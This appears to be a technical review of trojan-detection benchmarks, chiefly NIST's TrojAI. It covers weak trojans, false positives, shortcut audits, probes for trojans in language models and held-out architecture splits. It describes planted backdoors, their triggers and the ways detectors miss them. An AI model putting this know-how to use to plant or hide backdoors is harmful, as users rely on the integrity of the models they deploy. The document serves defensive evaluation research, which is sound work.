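The minimum accuracy is useful because a network that keeps mistaking one class for another may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained, and a detector can't easily tell which. The minimum trigger success rate is useful because the label "trojaned" is misleading if the planted trigger does nothing.

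But the rule for how often a trojan must work can also change a detector's score. In the earlier example of five models, the AUROC was 0.83 because C, a trojaned model, scored below one of the clean ones. If C's trojan works on 60% of triggered inputs and the rule requires 95%, C is excluded and the same detector's AUROC rises to 1.0.

It is unclear how many trojans TrojAI lost this way. It left 28,235 models out of its datasets, 15,464 of them from the March 2021 round. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the public release of these models, does not give the number that failed to meet the criterion for attack success. It warns that the models may be poorly trained.

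A strict ASR rule can also exclude whole types of trigger. Reese and colleagues list the success rates of 16 trojans that the organisers of a 2024 competition planted in a single image classifier. Eight had an ordinary object as their trigger, such as a fork or a donut, and worked on 18 to 43% of images. The other eight used artificial patches and textures and worked on 82 to 100%. Only five of the 16 would pass a 95% rule, all of them with patch or texture triggers. Yet an attacker might well prefer an ordinary object because it wouldn't look suspicious in a photograph.

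Attackers don't always need a reliable trojan. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 30%, the chance over ten attempts is 97%. Reese and colleagues add that a weaker trojan can be less conspicuous because it takes fewer poisoned examples to plant.

### How detectors do on weak trojans

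TrojAI's evaluators used models that NIST had trained but not released to test whether detectors built for strong trojans also find weak ones.

For question answering, the evaluators took trojaned models from the August 2023 round that met the standard for clean questions but had an F1 below 0.75 on triggered ones. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the triggered questions, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators ran every detector the teams had submitted up to March 2024 and calculated how well each one separated these models from the clean models in the original test set. The median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05. Detectors with high original scores didn't lose noticeably more than the others, so the evaluators concluded that the detectors had not overfitted to strong trojans.

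This is a surprisingly good result for the detectors, but they may have been responding to traces of poisoned training, whether or not the model had learned the trojan. The weak trojans were made by the same process as the strong ones, with the same kinds of poisoned data, so a detector that responded to those traces would do almost as well on them. The experiment can't distinguish this from a real ability to find weak trojans. Clean accuracy may also be a small confounder, because slightly more of the weak-trojan models were near its lower limit.

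NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes language models with call-and-response trojans, which are meant to make a model produce a certain output when given a certain word or phrase. The evaluators started with 40 unreleased models and kept the 12 that did well enough on MMLU and had an attack success rate below 95% for every trigger. They then ran each team's best detector on these 12. The top four detectors had all scored a perfect 1.0 on the original test set, but their scores on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance.

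Twelve models are too few to say how much performance detectors typically lose. The definition of "weak" is also broad enough to include a trojan that works 90% of the time. Neither test includes models with one strong trigger and one weak one, because the official rule required all triggers to be strong and the experiment required all of them to be weak. Still, if a detector can fall from perfect ranking to chance on trojans that don't meet the admission rule, its score on the official test doesn't show that it can find trojans in general.

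Stronger trojans are not always easier to find, though. In TrojAI's object-detection round of August 2022, detectors correctly classified 88% of the trojaned models with higher accuracy on triggered images and 75% of those with lower accuracy. But in the February 2023 round, they correctly classified 72% of the higher-accuracy models and 91% of the lower-accuracy ones. Reese and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because the accuracy figures come from validation images in one round and test images in the other. Until someone resolves the conflict, benchmark makers shouldn't assume they know whether an admission rule will raise or lower detection scores.

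### Clean models that look trojaned

False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI. Many occurred because detectors flagged a clean network's ordinary, consistent misclassifications as trojans. The teams had to build filters to remove such cases.

Adversarial examples cause a similar problem. These are inputs altered to make a trained network err, even though its training data was clean. Some alterations work on many images. If a detector finds a small patch that makes the network classify most stop signs as speed-limit signs, the patch may be a planted trigger or an adversarial patch, and one cannot tell which from the network's output alone.

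In October 2020, TrojAI moved straight from its second image round to its third, partly because of "concerns over false positives" (Kulp-McDowall, 2020, *Round 3 is Now Live!*). The third round kept the same design but added adversarial training, in which a network also learns from inputs altered to cause errors. This should make clean networks harder to fool, and so make planted triggers easier to distinguish from accidental weaknesses.

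It may also have created new difficulties. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector in a round, set the threshold at 0.5 and picked out every clean model that no more than half of the teams judged correctly. In nine of the 12 rounds these made up 4 to 14% of the clean models, and in the other three there were only one or two. They then compared the settings of these models with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size, to see which differences were too large to be chance.

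The misjudged clean models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. In the image round of February 2021, no other setting stood out. In some rounds, many of the misjudged models also shared a source of training data. But none of these patterns appeared in every round, and many clean models with the same settings were judged correctly. The researchers also tested many settings against a 95% threshold, so about one in 20 would stand out by chance. They do not claim that adversarial training causes the false positives.

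In one round, in March 2021, they found 36 misjudged models among 252 labeled clean, and half of the 36 had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews. This round needs particular caution because the 252 include the 47 models that really contained a trigger. Some of the apparent false positives may therefore be correct detections, and the patterns in their settings may partly reflect which models the packaging error affected.

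#### Searching clean networks for triggers

A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that a model acquires in ordinary training, without an attacker. The Johns Hopkins team looked for such weaknesses in the traffic-sign classifiers of September 2022. For each network, clean or trojaned, they optimised a patch to cause the same misclassification across many images. They tried patches of three sizes, placed on the sign and in the background, and ran each attack from five random starts.

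Large patches succeeded on nearly everything. Small patches covering 5 to 15% of the sign were the most relevant because they resembled TrojAI's planted polygons. On some trojaned networks, these small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, and in many of these cases the search had rediscovered the planted trojan. Of the highly successful patches on classes the attacker had targeted, 73% produced the attacker's chosen label.

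After the researchers removed patches that overlapped with a planted trojan in this way, clean and trojaned networks looked much the same. None of the remaining small patches had an ASR above 80%, while planted triggers almost always worked. Black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs did worse than optimised patches, so covering part of the sign wasn't enough. The team concluded that natural weaknesses are in effect a different class of attack, and that TrojAI's labels were sound.

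The conclusion is reasonable for this dataset, but the dataset was an easy case because only one of its 108 clean models had fooled most of the teams. An experiment on it can show that natural weaknesses were milder than planted triggers, but with so few shared false positives, it can't show much about whether those weaknesses cause them. Networks from the rounds with shared false positive rates of 10 or 14% would have been a better test. A search can also miss a trigger that exists, so the 80% is for the strongest weakness the researchers found, and there may have been stronger ones.

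A weakness need not take the form of a patch. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier of aerial images that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary could build a pitch on a military base to disguise it. The Johns Hopkins team proposed to measure such weaknesses by comparing error rates. For images of one true class, let p be the error rate when some attribute is present and p′ when it is absent, with n and n′ images in the two groups and p* the error rate of both together. The score is

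S = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

A score far from zero means that the error rate changes with the attribute by more than chance would explain. The researchers tried this on a satellite image classifier with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the hour between 8:00 and 9:00 had a score of −14.3, so the error rate in that hour differed sharply from other times.

That number somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme. The method also assumes that attributes such as hour and location are independent, which is doubtful for satellite images. The researchers had not yet run a trojan detector on models with high and low scores, so it is still a hypothesis that such weaknesses trigger false alarms.

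There is even less evidence about natural trojans in language models. A separate study in the TrojAI report defines them as unintended harmful behaviours that a model learns from untampered data, for example through stereotypes or accidental correlations. But its experiments use only planted triggers. One experiment compared two trojaned versions of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, with a clean version, using five prompts per trigger word. Each trojaned version attended more to its own trigger word ("thick" or "seriously") than the clean version did. This helps to explain how planted trojans work, but gives no estimate of how many clean language models have natural ones.

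### Triggers that do nothing

A detector could also flag a clean network merely because its training data contained the trigger. Benchmark makers can check for this by adding spurious triggers, which don't change the correct answer, to the training data.

Many of TrojAI's trojans were conditional. For example, a polygon changed the label only on one class of sign, in one part of the image or in one colour. To teach a trojaned network the condition, the testers also trained it on correctly labelled images in which the polygon should have no effect. Otherwise the network might have learned to predict the target class whenever the polygon appeared. Similarly, in the sentiment models, a phrase might change the predicted sentiment only in the first half of a review.

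Trigger images with correct labels can also serve as a control in clean models. Suppose a matched clean network is trained on stop signs with yellow squares that are still labeled "stop". It has no trojan, so it should be labeled clean even though the trigger was in its training data. If a detector flags such networks more often than ordinary clean ones, it is responding to unusual training data. Labeling networks only by whether the trigger appeared in training would misclassify these, so the benchmark's makers also have to record what the trigger was supposed to do.

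The evidence from TrojAI on spurious triggers is limited and mixed. The share of spurious triggers in the validation data made almost no difference to detection accuracy in the object-detection round of August 2022 or the question-answering round of August 2023. In the object-detection round of February 2023, it didn't affect the best team's detectors, but it did affect the much lower-scoring detectors from the International Computer Science Institute. None of these comparisons separates clean models that were exposed to a trigger from clean models that weren't, so they can't replace the control.

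### A third label, or a test of behaviour

The labels "trojaned" and "clean" are awkward for a model whose planted trojan works 30% of the time, or for an untampered model with a patch that works 75% of the time. How to treat such models depends on what the buyer wants to know. Whether anybody tampered with the model matters to someone investigating a supplier, and can be checked in the makers' record. But someone about to install the model in a car wants to know whether a sticker can make it misread a sign, and cares less about how the weakness got there.

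For the second buyer, the makers could label models by behaviour, searching each one for triggers and calling it trojaned if the best trigger works often enough. Deciding which triggers to allow is difficult. With no limit on size, nearly every traffic-sign network of September 2022 would count as trojaned, because large patches fooled almost all of them. With patches limited to 15% of the sign and a cut-off at an 80% success rate, the clean networks would still count as clean. But a search for patches could mislabel some trojaned networks, because it may miss a trojan that responds to a colour filter over the whole image. Labels from a search would also favour detectors that use a similar search, which would tend to find the same weaknesses and miss the same trojans.

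A more modest option is to add a third label. Benchmark makers would keep the recorded labels for clear cases and use the third for models whose planted trojan falls below the admission threshold and for clean models in which a search found a strong trigger. They would run detectors on both groups but report the results separately and exclude them from the main score. TrojAI's experiment with weak trojans did this for the first group, after the fact. This approach requires additional models, which matters little for small image classifiers but a great deal for language models.

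Any cut-off between trojaned and clean models is somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to publish each trojan's measured strength along with its label. Many of TrojAI's released datasets already include each trojaned model's performance on triggered examples. Anyone who also has a detector's outputs can use those figures to recalculate its AUROC with the cut-off at 95%, 75% or 30% and see how much the score depends on that choice.

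## Checking a collection of models for shortcuts before release

Benchmark makers who carefully match their clean and trojaned models can still introduce accidental differences, for example by training the last few hundred clean models with a newer version of their software. Before releasing a collection, they can check for such differences by trying to predict which models are trojaned from information unrelated to trojans. If they succeed, a detector could use the same shortcut.

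Similarly crude baselines have beaten serious methods elsewhere in computer security. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) revisits a test of detecting attack traffic from the Mirai botnet, and finds that counting packets per time window worked better than an ensemble of neural networks. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examines membership inference, the task of telling whether a text was in a model's training data. On several published test sets, its baselines beat the leading methods without using the model. Sometimes the dates mentioned in a text were enough, because the texts from outside the training data were newer.

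### Five tests, in order

Most of these tests use a simple classifier. The benchmark's makers train it on most of the models, predict the labels of the rest, and repeat with different splits until they have a prediction for every model. They can include the secret test models because they know all the labels. Each test gives an AUROC, ideally 0.5, which is chance level.

1. Predict the label from metadata alone. The classifier gets what the makers have on record about each model apart from its weights and its trojan: architecture, number of classes, number of epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy, file size, and incidental details such as the training date. TrojAI's records for the image round of September 2022 have 141 entries per model, but 76 of them describe triggers and have to stay out, since only trojaned models have triggers. If the score is high, the makers remove one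 entry at a time to find the cause. They can fix a telltale file size by saving all the models again with one script. An imbalance in architecture or epochs is more expensive, because they have to train more models or discard some.

2. Predict the label from crude statistics of the weights. A high score is ambiguous here, because planting a trojan changes the weights too. It tells the makers that they need matched clean models before they can trust the collection. A low score is mildly reassuring, though a stronger classifier might still find something.

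3. Run a detector on matched clean models. The classifier from the weight-statistics test is the obvious detector to start with. The makers compute two AUROCs, one for trojaned against ordinary clean models and one for trojaned against matched clean models. If these are 0.95 and 0.55, the detector has mostly learned to recognise the extra training, and the makers should replace the ordinary clean models with matched ones. If both are 0.95, the extra training isn't the explanation.

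4. Rank the models by clean accuracy alone, lowest first, separately for each task and architecture. Even a gap as small as the 0.7 percentage points in the stop-sign example of Gu and colleagues can matter. If accuracy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 points in both groups, this ranking already has an AUROC of 0.76. The makers can repair this by pairing each trojaned model with a clean one of nearly equal accuracy and dropping the rest. Training the trojaned models for longer to close the gap would just replace one shortcut with another.

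5. Repeat the tests a few hundred times with shuffled labels. The scores should centre on 0.5, and their spread shows how high a score can get by luck. If they centre well above 0.5, something is wrong with the audit itself. One common mistake is to pick the most informative weights using all the models, including those held out for testing.

For guesses on n₁ trojaned and n₀ clean models, the AUROC has a standard deviation of

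√( (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀) )

With 500 models of each kind, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.018, so a score of 0.56 deserves attention. With 50 of each, it gives 0.058, and anything between about 0.39 and 0.61 could be luck. With six of each, even 0.8 could be luck. Shuffling the labels is still better than relying on the formula, because the makers will have tried dozens of metadata entries and some will stand out by chance. To account for this, they can compare the best real score with the best score from each shuffled run.

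If the collection contains pairs of models trained from the same random seed, the makers should swap labels only within a pair, and keep both models in a pair on the same side whenever they hold models out. If they split a pair, a classifier that recognises the seed will give the held-out model the label of the one it trained on, which is always the wrong label. This pushes the AUROC below 0.5, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the collection has no shortcuts.

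Matched clean models also help with a problem that TrojAI's testers found in language models. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model trained on many copies of it would always follow "mercury" with the other two words, which made the trojan very easy to detect. But a clean model trained as often on a harmless phrase would presumably memorise that phrase too, so a detector that searches for memorised text would raise a false alarm. The testers later switched to trojans that change the meaning of the answer instead of producing fixed wording.

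#### Random patches as a baseline

The organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge used another crude baseline, which measures specificity, that is, whether a network reacts only to its own trigger. It pastes random triggers onto ordinary images, averages the network's output probabilities over all of them, and computes

score = Σ p̄_k · ln p̄_k

where p̄_k is the average probability of class k. This is the negative of the entropy, so it is higher when the predictions pile up in one class. Take a network that recognises ten digits. If its predictions stay evenly spread, the score is −2.30. If random patches send half of all images to one target class and leave the rest evenly spread, it is about −1.68.

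A high AUROC for this baseline means that the trojans aren't specific enough to their triggers, and that a detector can do well without being able to find more specific ones. The organisers' specificity training was meant to prevent this. The reaction to patches is part of the trojan's behaviour, so it isn't a shortcut in the strict sense.

### A score of 0.90 from architecture alone

A collection can look balanced and still fail the metadata test badly. Suppose it has 500 models of architecture A, of which 90% are trojaned, and 500 of architecture B, of which 10% are. Half of all the models are trojaned. A "detector" ignores the weights and outputs 0.9 for every A and 0.1 for every B. If we draw one trojaned and one clean model at random, there are three possibilities:

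| Trojaned model | Clean model | Probability | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | right |
| same architecture as the clean one | same architecture as the trojaned one | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 | tie |
| B | A | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within either A or B, every model has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the detector can't distinguish a trojaned model from a clean one of the same architecture.

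Cross-entropy would not have exposed this detector either. Its predicted probabilities are exactly right on average, so its cross-entropy is 0.325, which is below 0.345, the threshold for beating one of TrojAI's early rounds.

The pooled score is misleading because only 18% of the pairs compare models of the same architecture. If the trojaned shares are p and 1 − p in two equally large groups, a detector that ranks models by group alone scores p. A 60/40 split therefore gives only 0.60, but a detector can still use this shortcut on top of whatever real ability it has.

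Discarding models to balance such a collection is wasteful, because making each architecture half trojaned would leave only 50 trojaned and 50 clean models of each, or 200 out of 1,000. Training more models to even out the proportions is better if the makers have the compute. They should at least compute the AUROC within each architecture and report the average.

The within-group figures are useful even when the labels are balanced, because pooling can also make a good detector look worse than it is. If a detector ranks the models within each architecture perfectly but scores every model of architecture A above every model of architecture B, its pooled AUROC is only 0.75. Its developers can fix this difference in scale by adjusting the scores for each architecture.

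### Which training settings affect detectors

Analysts at NIST studied detectors that teams had already submitted to TrojAI to find which model settings made them make mistakes. By default, they used only detectors with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5, and they left out rounds with known errors or too few models.

For each detector, the analysts trained a decision tree to predict from a model's settings whether the detector would classify that model correctly. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as "did training take fewer than four epochs?". The analysts then used Shapley values to measure how much each setting contributes to the tree's predictions.

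A setting's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over every order in which the settings can be added. Suppose a tree predicts an 84% chance of a correct verdict on average, 94% for models with few epochs, 86% for models with a high learning rate and 95% for models with both. Adding the epochs first raises the prediction by 10 points, and adding them after the learning rate raises it by 9, so epochs get a value of 9.5 points. The learning rate gets 1.5 points, and the two values add up to the full 11-point increase. The analysts averaged the absolute values over all models, which gives the size of an effect but not its direction.

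In the object-detection round of August 2022, the number of epochs came out far ahead, with a value of 14 points against 5 for the runner-up, the learning rate. The detectors' average accuracy differed a great deal between training settings:

| Training setting | Detectors correct | Detectors correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 epochs | 94% | 75% |
| No photometric distortion of images | 95% | 79% |
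| Batch size of 4 or less | 92% | 81% |
| Learning rate above 0.0000003 | 85% | 68% |

Confusingly, the analysts also list the "number of epochs for early stopping or training" among the settings that made no difference in this round. That entry is presumably a limit set in advance, while the table gives the number of epochs each model actually trained for.

In many rounds, detectors' accuracy depended on training settings, but the direction of the effect varied, so longer training does not always make a trojan harder to detect. In the sentiment round of April 2021, detectors were correct 81% of the time on models trained for 94 epochs or more and 89% of the time on models trained for fewer. In the image round of February 2021, they did worse on the models trained for fewer epochs.

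#### How far to trust the trees

The analysis covers a tiny fraction of the possible models. The settings the analysts selected for the February 2021 image round allow about 900 million combinations, but the analysts had only about 300 models. With so few, two settings can easily be correlated by chance, which may make the wrong one look important in a tree.

Their margins of error also look too small. For August 2022, the figure of 94% has a margin of under one percentage point, based on 4,620 verdicts. But these verdicts come from 70 detectors judging the same set of about 66 models with fewer than four epochs. The verdicts are not independent, because most detectors will get an easy model right.

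In most rounds, the trees agreed with the detectors at least 95% of the time by the analysts' measure. Some of this agreement may be memorisation, which large trees are capable of, because the analysts did not limit tree size and apparently scored each tree on data that included the models it had learned from. In one reinforcement-learning round with only seven usable settings, agreement fell to 53%, and the analysts rightly drew no conclusions from it.

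#### Sensitivity and shortcuts

Even a reliable finding of this sort would not prove that a setting is a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts whether a model is trojaned, while the trees predict whether a detector is right. If half of the models trained for few epochs are trojaned, and half of those trained for many, the number of epochs doesn't help predict the label. Detectors could still do worse on the models trained for many epochs, for instance because longer training makes the trojan's trace in the weights fainter.

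A decision tree can also miss a shortcut. The detector in the example above looks only at the architecture, and it classifies 90% of the A models and 90% of the B models correctly. A tree trained to predict whether its verdicts are correct would therefore find that architecture makes no difference. NIST's analysts often found that detectors were insensitive to architecture. This suggests that the detectors work across architectures, but it can't rule out an architecture shortcut. The benchmark's makers have to check the labels directly, as in the metadata test.

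The published figures allow a partial check for August 2022. They imply that the detectors classified roughly 80% of the trojaned models and 87% of the clean ones correctly. If the number of epochs mattered only because it was correlated with the label, accuracy in both epoch groups would lie between those two numbers. It was 94% in one group and 75% in the other, so epochs, or something correlated with them, must have affected how hard the models were to classify. The analysis doesn't show whether epochs also predicted the label.

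A setting is more suspicious when it has opposite effects on clean and trojaned models. The August 2024 round, whose models identify the packing software used in Windows malware, shows a hint of this. Detectors caught 89% of trojaned models with low clean accuracy and 82% of other trojaned models. They correctly cleared 33% of clean models with high accuracy and 26% of other clean models. This pattern would appear if the detectors partly treated low accuracy as a sign of a trojan. The analysts suggest instead that the difficult models behave erratically or resemble clean ones too closely. The margins of error overlap and the detectors were weak, with an average AUROC of 0.72, so ranking the models by clean accuracy alone would be a better test for this shortcut.

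The most direct test is to train new models that differ only in the suspicious setting. NIST's analysts wrote a program that proposes the missing combinations of settings, but training a single image classifier took 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Balancing the settings beforehand takes less computing time. In February 2021 the testers had not controlled how often fog and rain appeared in the images, so the analysts could not interpret the effect. When the testers controlled this in September 2022, the analysts found that more fog or rain was associated with a drop of two to three points in detection accuracy.

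### Randomised addresses in malware traffic

Shortcuts can also enter through the models' ordinary task. NIST's Majurski (2024), in *cyber-network-c2-feb2024 is now Live ont he Leaderboard*, opened a TrojAI round on 10 February 2024 with models that detect botnet traffic, the messages between infected computers and whoever controls them. Each model reads the first 784 bytes of a network session as a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Those bytes include the packet headers, which contain the computers' network addresses. A model could therefore learn which computers in the dataset were infected and ignore what they were sending.

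The testers rebuilt the round, replacing the addresses in every packet with random ones to prevent overfitting to the headers. They otherwise kept the same dataset, poisoning methods and two architectures. NIST dates the new training set to 11 March 2024.

The testers had placed triggers only in the payload, the part after the headers, to keep the packets valid. If the clean models relied on addresses alone, the trojaned models might be the only ones that reacted to the payload. A detector could then find trojans by checking whether the payload affects a model's output. This is a conjecture, as the testers don't report that any detector worked this way.

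It is also unclear how the repair affected the scores. A trigger-inversion method from SRI reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the original round, and three detectors from another team averaged 0.81 on the rebuilt one. But the methods were different, and the testers had also increased the number of labelled training models from 48 to 384.

### False triggers for linear probes

In another experiment, TrojAI's evaluators built a control against a shortcut before they measured anything. They tested whether a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, can detect when a trojan is active in a language model. The task is to detect triggered inputs rather than trojaned models, but the same precautions apply.

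The evaluators took 40 of the 209 models trained for the April 2024 round and built a probe for every trojan at every layer. The probe's direction is the difference between two averages:

w = μ_active − μ_inactive

Here μ_active is the average activation at the last token of inputs that set off the trojan, and μ_inactive is the average for all other inputs. For a new input with activation h, the score is the dot product w · h.

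All the triggered texts ended with the trigger, while the clean texts broke off at a random point. If the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", a probe could score well just by recognising "thermometer". The evaluators therefore made a second set of clean texts that ended with a false trigger, which was only the last word of the real one.

Probes on the input embeddings, where the model has not yet combined any words, did quite well without false triggers as a control, but no better than chance with them. From about the fourth layer on, probes did equally well with and without false triggers, and the AUROC at each trojan's best layer averaged 0.935 in both cases. Recognising the last word therefore can't explain the results in the later layers.

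The probes might still have scored highly by recognising the whole trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer", because none of the clean texts contained all of it. A probe on a clean model might also learn to spot the phrase because it is unusual. The evaluators don't report a comparison with probes on a clean model, so the high scores are weaker evidence that the probes found the trojan itself.

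The scores also depended heavily on where the testers had put the target text (the output the trojan is supposed to produce) in the training data. The average AUROC was 0.998 when the target text came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger.

Part of this gap may come from the labels. The evaluators counted a trojan as active only if the target appeared within the next 50 tokens, so they labelled a triggered text inactive if the target didn't appear in that window. A probe that correctly recognised the trigger in such a text would lose points. This would presumably happen more often with targets that can appear anywhere.

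Pooling trojans that insert the target in two different ways also produced most of the correlation between the probes' AUROC and the attack success rate. The correlation was 0.82 over all trojans, but 0.48 within the group with immediate targets and −0.20 within the other group. The overall correlation therefore doesn't show by itself that reliable trojans are easier to detect.

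## Holding out architectures and attack types

A collection of models can pass every check for shortcuts and still make a detector look better than it is, because the test models may closely resemble the labelled models used to develop the detector. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the TrojAI leaderboard, warns that a detector's score applies only to the dataset it was tested on and doesn't indicate its general quality. How broad a conclusion a score can support depends on how the collection's makers split the models into training and test sets.

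### Four kinds of split

| Split | What is new in the test set | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the individual models | The detector works on more models from the same source |
| By architecture | The design of the network | The detector works on designs for which its developers had no labelled examples |
| By attack or trigger type | The kind of trojan | The detector works on trojans that its developers didn't train it to find |
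| By task | The models' job, such as reading film reviews instead of traffic signs | The detector recognises trojans whatever the model does |

A random split is the right choice for a buyer who keeps receiving the same kind of model and can train labelled examples of it. Other buyers need to know how well the detector works on architectures and attack types that were not in its training data.

One collection can provide several splits. Suppose it has four architectures and five attack types, with 50 models for each of the 20 combinations. The makers hold out one architecture and one attack type, which leaves 12 combinations, or 600 models, for training (minus a few kept for a random test). The other 400 models provide three more tests: 200 models with the new architecture and familiar attacks, 150 with familiar architectures and the new attack, and 50 where both are new. If a detector scores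 0.95 on the random test and 0.60 on the new architecture, its performance depends heavily on having been trained on models with the same architecture.

A single held-out architecture may happen to be easy, so the makers should hold out each of the four in turn and publish all four scores. A clean model has no attack type, so when they hold out attack types, they also have to decide where the clean models go. Matched clean models can go with their trojaned partners. Otherwise the makers have to divide the clean models at random and make sure that none appears on both sides of the split.

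Some detectors can't be used in every test. Linear weight classification needs labelled models of each architecture, so it can't classify models of a new one. A benchmark should record a guess of 0.5 for those models rather than leave the detector out, because it wouldn't help a buyer with an unfamiliar model either. Splits by task are harder still. TrojAI's evaluators wanted to run detectors on models from other rounds, but most detectors worked only for the task and type of data they were built for.

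### How related models leak across a split

A split can fail when a test model is closely related to models in the training set. Models are commonly related in three ways.

- **A shared checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights. If all the models descend from one checkpoint, a good score on a new attack supports a claim only about new attacks on that checkpoint. To support more, the makers have to hold out whole checkpoints with all their descendants.
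- **A shared seed.** Suppose the makers use one random seed for five trojaned models, and four of them end up in the training set. A classifier that recognises the starting weights can label the fifth correctly without detecting its trojan.
- **A shared trigger.** A detector can store every trigger it finds in the training models and try each one on the test models. If the same triggers appear on both sides, this lookup will catch most trojans. It will catch none whose trigger is new.

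Putting all related models on the same side of the split avoids this problem, but it is hard to do after training. If model A shares a seed with B, and B shares a trigger with C, all three belong together. In a collection that reuses seeds and triggers freely, such chains may connect nearly every model, leaving no clean split. It is easier to set aside separate checkpoints, seeds and triggers for the test set before training anything. In a split by architecture, the two sides should use the same types of trigger but different individual triggers, so that only the architecture is unfamiliar.

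### Old detectors on new rounds

TrojAI's evaluators took the detectors that teams had submitted to three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran them on the models from all three, measuring cross-entropy. Many of the August 2020 detectors did badly even on their own round. The evaluators describe the better teams' results as follows:

| Detectors built for | Team | Own round | Other rounds |
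|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue–Rutgers | good | slight success on December, poor on February |
| August 2020 | SRI | good | slight success on both |
| December 2020 | ARM–UC San Diego | good | poor on both |
| December 2020 | SRI | a little worse than ARM's | a little better than ARM's |
| December 2020 | Purdue–Rutgers | good | several good on August, none good on February |
| February 2021 | SRI | good | not good on either |
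| February 2021 | Purdue–Rutgers | good | some good on August and fair on December |

The evaluators count it as a programme success that some teams, such as Purdue–Rutgers, produced detectors that worked on more rounds over time. But by February 2021 the labelled training models from earlier rounds were public, so a team could check a new detector on them before submitting it. Success on a round older than the detector is therefore weaker evidence than success on a newer one, and no team's detectors did well on a newer round. Even the step from the August round to the December round was hard, although the December round mainly added adversarial training.

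Cross-entropy may exaggerate the failure, because a detector that still ranks a new round's models correctly can score badly if its probabilities are too high or too low. The rounds also differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the test whether architecture, triggers or training caused the losses. The test does resemble what a buyer faces when using an older detector on newer models.

### Familiar and unfamiliar architectures

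NIST's analysts, who studied which model settings affect detectors, reached two conclusions that seem to conflict. Detectors were often insensitive to well-known architectures, yet teams did badly on newer ones. In the February 2021 image round, for instance, the architecture shifted detection accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. In September 2022, some teams' accuracy varied much more:

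| Team | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Computer Science Institute | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Indiana University (IUB) | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| SRI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

The analysts still describe sensitivity to architecture in this round as low across teams. The table shows the three teams whose accuracy varied most, and IUB contributed only 16 of the 96 detectors analyzed. If no other team's accuracy had varied, IUB's 28-point gap would have produced an average gap of less than five points. An average over teams can therefore hide a serious weakness in one team's detectors.

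IUB's 28-point gap is probably not due to chance. The analysts' margins of error, at less than three points, are too narrow, as in their other rounds. With about 72 models per architecture, a fairer margin for MobileNetV2 would be about 11 points, which is still far smaller than the gap.

The table is weaker evidence that newer architectures are harder. MobileNetV2 is older than the vision transformer but was the hardest architecture for two of the three teams. The third team, SRI, did worst on the vision transformer, but its margins of error overlap.

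None of these figures comes from a split by architecture, so they don't show how well a detector works on an architecture missing from its training set. NIST gave the teams 288 labelled training models from a small set of architectures, presumably the same three as in the test set, so IUB's 67% is most likely a poor result on a familiar architecture. The same goes for the question-answering round of August 2023, where detectors correctly classified about 94% of the MobileBERT models and 74% of the TinyRoBERTa models. The two conclusions are compatible because the first is an average over familiar architectures, while the second is based on particular architectures and teams.

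Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ArcGen*, tested MNTD and a similar query-based method, Universal Litmus Patterns, on architectures included in the detectors' training and on others that were not. On traffic-sign networks with patch triggers, the two methods had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98 for a simple convolutional network that was included in training. For MobileNetV2, which was not included, their AUROCs were 0.47 to 0.54, roughly chance.

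The cause seems to be that a model's outputs depend on its architecture as well as on any trojan. When Yang and colleagues plotted the features that the two methods extract, models with different architectures formed separate groups. Even among clean networks, average accuracy on traffic signs was 92% for the simple network and 97% for ResNet-18. There is little reason to expect a classifier that has learned to separate clean from trojaned models in one group to work on another.

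ArcGen, their own method, is designed to remove this dependence. It passes the outputs through extra layers and trains a second network to predict the architecture from the result. Training penalises the extra layers whenever that prediction is right, so they learn to discard information about the architecture. It also pushes them to give similar results for models that have the same trojan but different architectures. In a study of 16,896 models, the researchers report an improvement on unseen architectures of 42.5% in the most favourable comparison. The method needs many labelled models. For traffic signs it used 512 networks of each of three architectures, over five times as many models as TrojAI's training set of September 2022.

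### Unfamiliar attacks

Detection accuracy can vary widely between attack types even under a random split. In TrojAI's language round of January 2022, detectors correctly classified only 32% of the models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of all other models, clean ones included. This type accounted for only 4% of the verdicts, so leaving it out would raise overall accuracy only from about 84% to 86%. Benchmark makers should therefore report results for each attack type, whichever split they use.

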